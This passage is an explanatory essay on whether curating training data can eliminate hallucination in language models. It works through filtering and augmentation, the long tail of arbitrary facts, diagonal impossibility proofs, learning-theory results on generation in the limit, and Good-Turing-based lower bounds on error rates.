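# Whether data curation can eliminate hallucination in language models when the range of possible questions is unbounded

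## What curation is meant to fix

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about everything from spelling to medicine. Some of the answers are hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements presented as true.

Since models draw most of their factual knowledge from text, an obvious remedy for hallucination is to improve that text. Data curation means choosing, cleaning, weighting and adding to the text that developers train a model on. It includes filtering, which removes documents, passages or examples, and augmentation, which adds text, usually paraphrases, question-answer pairs or other material generated from existing sources. The claim that curation can eliminate hallucination is much harder to defend than the claim that it can make hallucination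 rarer, because users may ask anything and every dataset is finite.

### How a model comes to have an answer for everything

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they fit a base model to a large corpus, much of it from the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this stage as often the most data-intensive part of the work. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, training minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the corpus, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to x.

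Nothing in that formula refers to truth. The corpus has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model has only examples of fluent language to imitate.

A language model needs very little training to learn that a date follows the words "was born on", because that pattern holds for everyone. It has to learn each person's date separately. If it has learned nothing about a person, its best available forecast spreads the probability over the whole calendar, but sampling from that forecast still produces a specific date that looks as precise as a correct one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Its answers in three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is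 in autumn.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) describes its two usual steps. The model is first trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and then reinforcement learning rewards the kind of output that people prefer. The model could learn to say "I don't know" during this stage, but it often learns to answer regardless, because the example responses always contain an answer or because the tests that developers optimise for give a blank no more credit than a wrong guess.

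### False compared with what?

A model's output can contradict facts about the world or a document that the user has supplied. Huang and colleagues give an example of each. In one, a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. In the other, a model summarising a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region gives the source as "mountain ranges".

The two standards sometimes conflict. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination, while someone who works on general question answering might call it correct. Curation mostly affects whether a model meets the first standard, truth about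 the world, because the model receives a supplied document only after training.

Some researchers use a third standard, the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training data or with the user's input. On this definition, a model whose data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place.

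The measured benefit of curation depends on whether a model's output is judged against its training corpus or against the world. If a model faithfully repeats an error from its corpus, Bang and colleagues would not call the result a hallucination, so removing that error could not lower the hallucination rate as they measure it. Removing it would still count as an improvement when output is judged against the world. Liu and colleagues therefore have good reason to ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced.

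### One birthday, four ways to get it wrong

Suppose a user asks a language model for the birthday of an obscure retired piano tuner. Query coverage is the share of users' questions that the training data allow a model to answer, directly or by inference. The model can give a wrong date because its training data don't cover the question, but it can also get the date wrong when they do.

**The date is absent from the corpus**, and the model gives one anyway. Filtering cannot supply a missing fact, and it can cause the gap by discarding the only page with the date as low-quality. Augmentation can help if somebody has a record of the birthday and thinks to include it before anyone asks. Huang and colleagues describe two larger categories of missing information: events that happened after the developers collected the data, and material that copyright keeps out of the corpus.

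**The date is present but wrong.** For example, a local newspaper misprinted it and the model repeats the misprint. Filtering is best suited to this kind of error. The standard example is a popular misconception, such as the belief that Edison alone invented the light bulb, which a model absorbs because the corpus repeats it so often. But a filter has to detect an error before it can remove it, and while reference works contradict the Edison story, there may be no source that contradicts the newspaper. Augmentation can also counter a wrong date by adding the right one often enough to outweigh it, but only if someone has the right one.

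**The date is present and correct, but the model did not learn it in a usable form.** *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and having it supply the answer. It tested recall with four ordinary questions, two phrasings in each direction (from the subject to the answer and back). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason at length first.

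Those failure rates come from a strict test, in which a model had to get all four questions right more than half the time. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the obscure pages and 99.5% of those from the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. For these facts, obscurity hurt recall much more than storage. A piano tuner with no Wikipedia page is more obscure than anything in that test, so near-complete storage may not extend to facts about such a person.

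Limited memory can also cause hallucination. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat a model as having to tell a small set of true statements from a vast number of plausible false ones, using limited memory. They prove that under the usual training loss, the most memory-efficient model gives high confidence to every true statement and the same high confidence to some of the false ones, even with perfect data and optimal training. The setting is idealised, but they found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on ISBNs.

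Augmentation can help somewhat with this kind of failure by restating the birthday in other words and as a question with its answer. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding question-answer pairs during pretraining for this purpose. Filtering can help only indirectly. Guo and Li argue that different kinds of knowledge compete for a model's memory, so a filtered corpus might leave more room for the facts that remain.

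**The date follows from other facts, but the model does not infer it.** Perhaps one page mentions that the tuner was born on the day the town's bridge opened, and another page dates the opening. The corpus then contains the answer, but only for a model that combines the two pages. Huang and colleagues note that models can fail such multi-step questions even when they have every fact they need. They also list the "reversal curse" as a failure of reasoning, in which a model that learned "A is B" may be unable to answer when someone asks about B. Calderon and colleagues dispute that explanation. In their multiple-choice tests, models recognized the answers to reversed questions about as well as the answers to direct ones, or better, which suggests that the models had stored the link but couldn't retrieve it. In practice, the boundary between failing to recall a fact and failing to infer it is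 blurry.

Augmentation can add text that states the conclusion, in this case the birthday, explicitly. That fixes one question, but facts combine in far more ways than anyone could write out. Filtering can do little here except keep the page about the bridge.

### Arbitrary facts and rules

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no rule or pattern lets anyone infer it from other facts. The tuner's bridge is an exception, but only because the opening date is itself on record. Kalai and colleagues make the idea precise by supposing that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random from the possible answers, independently of all the others. Learning a million birthdays would then not help a model guess the next one. In OpenAI's analogy, an algorithm can learn to label pet photos "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm, however advanced, can learn to label them with the pet's birthday.

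Other answers follow from a rule, as the tuner's age on any given day follows from her date of birth. A model that has learned a rule from finitely many examples can apply it to questions that appear nowhere in its data, and when it gets one wrong, the cause may not be missing data. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it returned 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and got the correct answer, 1. Assuming the two models had similar training data, the researchers attributed the difference to the models rather than the data.

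An unbounded range of questions does not by itself prevent curation from working. There are infinitely many sums, and a pocket calculator handles any that fit on its display. Arbitrary facts are the problem, because each one needs its own entry in the data and new ones keep arising. Most belong to the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in text.

### Prevention, inevitability and rarity

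Surveys tend to present curation as a way to prevent hallucination. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) traces hallucination to missing knowledge and to false knowledge absorbed in pretraining, and calls data management "a promising solution". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise credits careful filtering and giving extra weight to reliable sources such as Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues argue that filtering works because it addresses the problem at its source, but they add that current methods are hard to scale to growing datasets and often miss errors in machine-written text.

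The fullest recent version of the case is by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*. They list curation under "prevention" and recommend fact-checking and deduplicating the corpus, then broadening it by searching for topics it under-represents. This is sensible advice for dates that are wrong or absent. Their headline result for curation is a tenfold drop in memorisation, from 1.926% to 0.189%, but this measures how much training text a model reproduces, not how often it is wrong. Their result for broader coverage is more relevant, because it measures accuracy on factual questions, which rose from about 25% to 55%. That is a big improvement, but it still leaves about 45% of the questions without a correct answer. Lamba and colleagues write that real-world deployments cannot completely eliminate hallucinations, so by "prevention" they mean making them less likely.

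Other authors call hallucination inevitable. Chris Tozzi argues in TechTarget's *Why does AI hallucinate, and can we prevent it?* that more and better data lower the risk, but no dataset can cover every possible prompt. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that models predict plausible text without verifying it, and that the world changes after training. Xu and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues (both 2024) give formal arguments, based on computability theory, that some false answers will remain whatever the training data.

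Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that kind of theorem but deny that it matters much in practice, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. There are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, for instance, but almost nobody sends one. Suzuki, He and colleagues prove that with suitable training and enough good data, developers can push the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as they like. Their theorem does not show that anyone could collect enough data about piano tuners.

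Kalai and colleagues show that even error-free data leave a well-fitted base model with some hallucinations. People often cite this result to argue that the problem is permanent, as Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* does. But Kalai and colleagues explicitly say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

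Much of this disagreement arises because people are measuring different things. Eliminating hallucination means giving no false answers to any question users might ask, while reducing it means giving a smaller share of false answers to the questions users do ask or a test contains. An experiment on a finite test can support only a claim of reduction, and a proof that some errors must remain doesn't show that they are common.

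A claim that hallucination has been eliminated also means little without an answer rate, the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system that declines every question never hallucinates. The question is therefore how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

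## Why no finite dataset covers every question

How much a system can answer without error depends on what people can ask it. An "unbounded" range of questions can mean three different things, and curation can do more about some of them than others.

There are infinitely many possible questions, because a question is a string of characters and anyone can make a longer one by adding a word. Most of the impossibility theorems rely on this kind of infinity. Nearly all of those strings are gibberish, though, and nobody will ever type most of the rest.

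The world keeps producing new facts, so any corpus goes out of date. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that a system working under these conditions can't count on the future resembling its past data. Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day and still expects to be fed on the day the farmer slaughters it. Xu concludes that hallucination is inevitable, but the argument shows only that no finite experience can guarantee that the next generalisation will be right, not that it will be wrong. A system could also reply "I don't know" to anything outside its records. Xu objects that such a system would be of little use, because a system that has learned that 1+1=2 and x*2=x+x should be able to work out 1*2.

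The third is the long tail of questions that people do ask, but each only rarely. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyses more than 14 million real search requests and finds that a few queries recur often while very many hardly recur at all. The average similarity between queries was 0.12, on a scale where identical queries score 1 and random ones about 0. The service handles searches by AI agents, so this is only indirect evidence of what people type into a chatbot. Curation has the most to gain in the long tail, because a finite dataset could in principle cover most of it, but it is hard to know which rare questions will come up. The share of facts that appear only once in a corpus gives a rough idea of how many facts it has missed.

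### Counting the questions

Suppose a curator has a database of one million entities, such as people, towns and companies, with 20 attributes each. That makes 20 million single facts. Writing them out at ten words each takes 200 million words.

Users also ask for comparisons, such as which of two companies is older. A million entities form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and with 20 attributes to compare, there are about 10^13 questions, or half a million for every fact in the database. Writing them out at ten words each would take 10^14 words. There are about 3 × 10^18 such questions for groups of three entities.

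Nobody could write down which company is older for every possible pair, but a model that has learned both founding dates can infer the answer. To cover questions like these, a model has to infer most answers instead of relying on stored ones.

A missing fact also affects every question whose answer must be inferred from it. If the founding date of one company is missing, the model lacks a fact it needs for 999,999 comparisons. If 10% of the single facts are missing at random, 19% of the two-way comparisons (1 − 0.9²) and 27% of the three-way ones lack at least one of their facts. Conversely, adding one date can make almost a million comparisons answerable. Adding single facts is therefore a much better use of a curator's time than writing out comparisons, as long as the model can recall the facts and combine them, which models sometimes failed to do in Calderon and colleagues' tests.

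### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give the best-known argument that no amount of data can eliminate hallucination. In their simplified world, a function f assigns exactly one correct output, f(s), to every string s. A language model is any program that takes a string, always finishes, and returns a string. Training gives the model any number of correct pairs (s, f(s)), and the model passes through a series of states as it sees more of them. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, in every one of these states, its output differs from f(s) for at least one string s. This definition covers more than false statements, because a refusal or a correct answer worded differently from f(s) also counts as a failure.

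The proof adapts a method that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It begins with a list of models that a program can generate one after another. One such list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues take every existing language model to be one of these.

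1. Put every training state of every model into a single list: state 0, state 1, state 2 and so on.
2. List all possible strings in the same way: s0, s1, s2 and so on.
3. Make a table with a row for each state and a column for each string, and enter each state's output.
4. Go down the diagonal of the table and define the correct answer to each string as something other than the entry there.

With three states and yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

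| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| State 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| State 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

State 0 is wrong about s0, state 1 is wrong about s1, and so on through an infinite list, so every state of every model makes at least one mistake.

The construction defines the correct answers from the model's outputs, and the model's state depends on the correct answers it was trained on. This isn't circular if training goes through the strings in order. State k then depends on at most the answers to the first k strings, s0 to s(k−1), which the construction has already fixed by the time it reaches string k.

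Xu and colleagues then extend the result from one mistake to infinitely many. They choose the correct answer to string k so that it differs from the outputs of states 0 to k. State 5, for example, is wrong about s5 and every string after it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) state the same theorem in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, but their printed proof has a slip. They choose which model to contradict on string k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k+1, which is always k, so their construction contradicts each model only once.

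Xu and colleagues rule out a single model that could be trained to match every possible f, where f is a set of correct answers. In their proof, they fix the models first and then construct an f that those models get wrong. But for any one computable f, the program that computes f never gets it wrong. Mohsin and colleagues therefore read too much into the theorem when they take it to mean that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". Xu and colleagues also don't show that the facts people ask about resemble the f in their proof.

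Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which there is one fixed set of correct answers that no computable model can give without error. Those answers can't be computable, since a program that computed them would be a model with no errors.

Curation can't get around the theorem, because the theorem already assumes error-free training pairs in any finite number. It is also a poor guide to what curation achieves in practice, since it applies whether the data is good or bad. Its most concrete application is to tasks that need more computation than the model can perform, such as Xu and colleagues' example of listing every string of length n that uses only two characters. For n = 40 the list has more than a trillion entries, and no training corpus will help a model that has time to produce only a few thousand entries.

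Xu and colleagues say that their result does not apply when a model gets information about f from outside its training pairs, for instance from a database. Bowen Xu objects that real inputs have a maximum length, so the set of possible questions is finite and a training set could in theory contain all of them. That is correct, but it helps a curator little in practice, as the numbers in Suzuki and colleagues' reply will show.

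*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* works out what limit remains when a system may abstain. A program P can ask the system "Does P print yes?" and then print "no" if the system answers yes, and "yes" if it answers no or abstains. Either definite answer is wrong. If the system abstains, it avoids the error, but P prints "yes", so the system has failed to give the correct answer.

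The general theorem covers formal theories rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness results to apply. No program can answer yes to every statement such a theory proves and no to every statement it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. In simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can settle every statement. A system that never errs on mathematical questions may therefore have a limited answer rate, depending on the subject.

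### An infinite set of failures can be rare

Suzuki and colleagues reply to the diagonal argument by pointing out that even infinitely many failures can have a tiny total probability. They prove that enough good data can make failures as rare as anyone likes, using a learner that only memorises its training questions and their answers. It returns the stored answer if it has memorised the question, and an empty string otherwise.

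The guarantee has two main conditions. Every training answer must be acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues say the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. The training questions must also be independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. Saying in advance how much data is enough also requires knowing something about how long the questions are.

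Suzuki and colleagues count an empty string as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. But an empty string isn't a false statement, and if all the training answers are true, this learner never says anything false. In effect, their theorem is about query coverage. It shows that enough data makes the share of questions the learner has never seen arbitrarily small.

The amount of data follows from a short calculation. Let N be the number of possible strings of up to n characters, and q the share of users' questions that are longer than that. The learner can afford to miss all of the long questions, and also the rarest short ones, up to a combined probability of q. Each remaining short question has a probability of at least q/N. The chance that m random draws all miss such a question is at most e^(−qm/N), so the chance that they miss any of them is at most N × e^(−qm/N). That falls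 below 2q once

m > (N/q) × ln(N/2q).

With that many examples, the failure rate is below 2q with a probability of at least 1 − 2q. Suzuki and colleagues simplify by replacing N with a larger number, A^(n+1), where A is the number of symbols in the alphabet. (The appendix prints the symbol for the set of all strings in place of the alphabet, which would make the requirement infinite, but the last line of the proof has it right.)

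Suppose questions are written with 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space, and 1% of them are longer than 20 characters, the length of "When was mozart born". Then 27^21 is about 1.1 × 10^30, the logarithm in the formula is about 73, and the formula requires about 8 × 10^33 examples for a failure rate below 2% with at least 98% probability. Using the exact number of strings, 4.4 × 10^28, reduces this to about 3 × 10^32, which is still unattainable.

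Suzuki and colleagues say that such numbers don't predict how much data a useful model needs. They wanted to answer the diagonal argument on its own terms, so they assume nothing about grammar, meaning or what people like to ask. The formula has to work even if users are as likely to type any random string of letters as a question about Mozart, and even if the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. They also prove that a better learner would not help much under those assumptions. If the training set is at most half as large as the set of possible questions, for any learner there is some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions that makes that learner wrong at least half the time on average. Success with realistic amounts of data therefore has to come from regularities in language and in the world.

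The result changes greatly if we assume, more realistically, that users ask only for the 20 million single facts in the database, each in one fixed wording. It would then take about 4 × 10^10 randomly drawn examples to keep the unseen share below 1%, with the same 98% probability. A curator working from a list could include each fact once and need only 2 × 10^7, about two thousand times fewer, because random draws keep repeating common questions while rare ones are still missing. Deliberate curation has this advantage over collecting more text only if the curator has the list.

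For arbitrary facts, however, the pessimistic assumption about answers is accurate. A better learner can cope with new wordings of a question but can't supply a birthday it has never seen. New facts also break the theorem's conditions, and Bowen Xu's criticism is fair on this point. Suzuki and colleagues treat the acceptable answers as fixed and assume that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. Neither is true of a model still in use after the world has changed.

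### Saying something true and being able to say everything true

A separate group of results concerns what a learner can do with only true examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and an algorithm. A "language" in this game is any infinite set of valid strings, which here can be the set of all true statements. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite but must be countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

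The adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm has to produce a string from K that it hasn't seen. Nobody tells it whether it was right. It wins if it makes no mistakes after some point.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm can win for every countable list of candidates. This was surprising, because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that for most interesting lists no algorithm can work out which language K is. But producing valid strings is easier than identifying the language. Suppose one candidate contains all strings, the other contains only strings of even length, and every example so far has had even length. The algorithm can't tell which candidate is K, but it can produce another even-length string, because that is valid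 either way.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains how the general algorithm extends this idea. At each step, the algorithm takes the candidates that fit all the examples so far and selects a chain of them, each contained in the one before. It then produces a new string from the last language in the chain that it has reached by that step. Eventually the chain includes K, and every language after K is a subset of K, so everything the algorithm then produces is valid. In general, the algorithm cannot determine when it has reached that stage.

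The algorithm's output can become very narrow as a result. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program that produced "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts that the algorithm must complete, but they accept any valid continuation. A person who asks for someone's birthday wants the correct date, so winning this game falls far short of answering whatever people ask.

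Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm could have both breadth and validity. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that for most lists of candidates it can't. In their version, the examples are drawn at random from K, and all are valid. Breadth means the trained model can produce every valid string it hasn't seen, and validity means it can produce nothing else. They prove that when identification is impossible for a list, no model that generates text token by token can achieve both, even as the number of examples grows without limit.

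The proof shows that a perfect generator could be used to identify K. A program can check whether a token-by-token model can produce a given string. If the model's possible outputs matched the unseen part of K exactly, these checks would reveal which candidate was K. Gold and Angluin's results rule out such identification, so no such generator exists.

The result applies only to an exact match, and partial breadth is sometimes possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that works for every countable list. It makes only finitely many mistakes and eventually produces at least half of K. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it is not allowed to repeat the adversary's examples. But this figure counts everything the algorithm produces over an endless run in which it keeps receiving new examples,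 whereas chatbot users deal with one trained model at a time. Mehrotra and colleagues note that for some lists, no algorithm can guarantee that every model it produces after some point will cover even a fixed fraction of K.

Kalavasis and colleagues' most useful finding for curation is that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list if it receives negative examples (strings marked as not belonging to K) as well as valid strings. They suggest that feedback in post-training could serve as negative examples. Curators who find falsehoods in a corpus may therefore do better to label them as false than to delete them all, because the labels give a learner information that deletion would not.

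### When some of the examples are false

All of those results assume that every example is valid, and no web corpus comes close to meeting that assumption. Mehrotra and colleagues let the adversary include invalid strings and leave out valid ones. They find that, for every countable list, an algorithm can still learn to produce only valid strings if the share of invalid examples shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The total number of invalid examples may be infinite, and the adversary may leave out any number of valid strings as long as infinitely many remain.

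If the share of invalid examples does not shrink, no method can guarantee valid output for some lists of candidate languages. For example, there could be three candidates, with every string belonging to exactly two of them, and an adversary that shows the three kinds of string in rotation. Whichever candidate is K, about a third of the examples are invalid. The examples look the same in all three cases, and no string is valid in all of them, so no output is safe. At smaller error rates, only longer lists cause this problem. At 1%, valid output can be guaranteed for any list of up to 100 candidates, but not for some longer finite list.

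This standard is hard to meet because the filter would have to keep improving as the corpus grows. If the proportion of false statements in the unfiltered corpus stays the same, a filter that catches 90% of them reduces the share of falsehoods, but that share doesn't shrink any further as the corpus grows. Mistakenly discarding good text is less of a problem under this result, since omissions don't stop an algorithm from learning to produce valid strings.

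Breadth is more fragile. A finite number of false or missing examples doesn't affect the guarantee of partial breadth over a whole run, but infinitely many can destroy it for some lists, even when their share of the data shrinks to zero. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that restricting the order of the data, so that hard examples can't come much too early, restores partial breadth in their abstract game. They suggest, but have not proved, that presenting easier material first may help real language models cope with noisy corpora.

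Even one false example can matter if an algorithm must stop making mistakes by a time that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Under this requirement, *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) finds a collection of languages that an algorithm can handle with clean data but not with a single invalid string added. The paper also shows that if an algorithm can handle a collection with one invalid string, some algorithm can handle it with any fixed number of them. The collections that one invalid string makes impossible to handle are all uncountable, because earlier work had shown that every countable collection can still be handled.

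Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, produce uncountable collections. Suppose there is an endless list of people, each with a birthday on any day of the year, and each complete assignment of birthdays is a possible world. No numbering can include all these worlds, because Cantor's method always constructs one that is missing. In that world, the first person has a different birthday from the one they have in world 1, the second has a different birthday from the one they have in world 2, and so on.

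Panigrahi and colleagues study uncountable collections. They allow an algorithm to make mistakes forever and ask how low its long-run error rate can be. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection on which that is the lowest rate an algorithm can achieve. For another collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct new string.

These are worst cases, and the number of real people is finite, but a birthday is no easier to infer in a finite world.

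## The errors that remain when the training data are clean

A curator can estimate from a sample alone how much it leaves out, even though nobody can infer a missing birthday from the birthdays on record. This estimate underlies the best-known statistical argument that a model will hallucinate even if every statement in its training data is true.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a researcher picks birthday notices at random from a newspaper's archive, and the first ten concern these people:

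Ana, Bo, Ana, Cy, Bo, Ana, Di, Ana, Bo, Ed.

The missing mass is the probability that the next notice will be about somebody not on this list. The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once, also called the singleton rate. Cy, Di and Ed appear once each, so the estimate is 3/10, or 30%.

This works because the notices are random draws, so any of the ten was equally likely to come last. A notice in last place would introduce a new person only if the other nine didn't mention that person, which is true of three notices, those for Cy, Di and Ed. So 30% is a reasonable guess at how often the last draw brings in somebody new. Strictly, this estimates the missing mass after nine draws instead of ten, but in a sample of N items the average difference is at most 1/N.

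The singleton rate is the number of people who appear only once divided by the number of notices, not by the number of people. Three of the five people appear only once, so the estimate is 30%, not 60%. The denominator is easy to get wrong because Kalai and colleagues sometimes describe the rate informally as the share of "birthday facts" that appear once, but their formal definition divides by the number of training examples.

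Ten notices are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million independent draws, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass, according to a guarantee that Kalai and colleagues cite. With 100 million draws, the margin is about 0.06 points. The guarantee holds for any distribution, so it covers an archive with a few celebrities and a very long tail.

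### Why a calibrated model hallucinates

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) connect this estimate to language models. They make the conditions as favourable as they can: every training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, all the facts are true, the documents are drawn independently from a fixed source, and the model generates text without a prompt.

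Kalai and Vempala's result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. They apply the same idea to statements. If a model generates each of a group of statements with probability z, then on average each should make up a share z of the source text. Paraphrases count as the same statement, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes in restating the result.

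In the newspaper example, about 30% of future notices will concern people outside the sample. A calibrated model must therefore assign roughly that much probability to statements that were not in its training data. The data don't indicate which of these statements are true, and each new person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones (ignoring leap years), so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

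With n training documents, Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the result holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The last term is tiny for a large corpus. The term before it is tiny only if falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one. For bare birthdays it is 300/364, or about 82 percentage points, so this version gives no guarantee unless the singleton rate is higher than that. Kalai and Vempala had richer statements in mind, such as who ate which sandwich at which restaurant on which day and why. False statements of that kind vastly outnumber true ones. If half of all such posts appear only once, Kalai and Vempala would expect a calibrated model to be wrong in about half of the posts of this kind that it generates.

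The bound applies to each type of fact separately, and for some types it is close to zero. Most academic papers appear in several places, such as other papers' reference lists, authors' CVs and publication indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent citations, even though this is one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic or anything else that follows from a rule.

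### From judging answers to producing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and Vempala with Nachum and Zhang, adds questions and the option to abstain, both of which the 2024 result lacks. It also uses a different proof, which starts from the task of judging whether a proposed answer to a question is valid. This seems easier than answering the question.

A test of whether answers are valid can be built from question-answer pairs. Half the pairs come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half combine a question with a wrong answer chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can classify the pairs without further training. It labels a pair valid if its probability of giving that answer to the question is above a threshold, and invalid otherwise. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, or 1/364 for birthdays.

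A model can fail the test by accepting a wrong date. Each wrong date makes up 1/364 of the wrong-answer items about that person, and wrong-answer items make up half of the test. But the model accepts a date only if it would produce that date more than 1/364 of the time. These mistakes are therefore at least twice as common when the model answers questions as they are in the test.

The model can also fail by rejecting a correct date. Suppose it rejects 20% of the valid pairs, and those errors make up 10% of the whole test. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because each question has only one or two valid responses, and any that fall below the threshold have a probability of at most 1/364 each. So almost 20% of the model's output is wrong, again about twice its error rate on the test.

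Adding the two kinds of mistake together gives Kalai and colleagues' main inequality:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **err** is the probability that the model's response is an error, when questions come up as often as they do in training.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the test that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- **c** is a question, or more generally a prompt.
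- **|V_c|** is the number of valid responses to c, and the maximum is over all questions.
- **|E_c|** is the number of plausible but wrong responses to c, and the minimum is over all questions.
- **δ** is the calibration error. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that the model rates above the threshold, 1/min|E_c|, and the share of the training distribution that it rates above it.

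The inequality holds for a base model of any architecture, provided the training distribution contains no errors. It covers errors in general, including hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training data to lead to more errors in the model's output.

For a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so the second term is at least 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which has no calibration term, and use it to show how a weak model can fail on perfect data. Their example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart. If the prompts are equally common, it gets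 at least half of its completions wrong, however much text it is trained on.

### A singleton rate of 20%

Arbitrary facts cause a different problem. If the training data never mention the piano tuner's birthday, no model can do better than a coin toss at judging whether a proposed date is correct. Half of the test items about her give the correct date, so a model that rejects all 365 dates scores 50%, as does a model that accepts them all. A model that accepts only some dates also scores 50% on average, because each date is equally likely to be the correct one.

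Kalai and colleagues prove this by supposing that the answers to all the unseen questions are chosen after training. This doesn't affect the result, because training could not have depended on those answers. The model therefore misjudges at least about half of the missing mass, and the main inequality multiplies that half by 2, which gives the full missing mass.

Since the singleton rate estimates the missing mass, they can state the result in terms of something a curator can count. With N training examples, a singleton rate of sr and at least 99% probability,

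err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". A singleton here is a question that the training data answer exactly once, not counting "I don't know" responses.

They also construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate, with at least 99% probability, is no higher than

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

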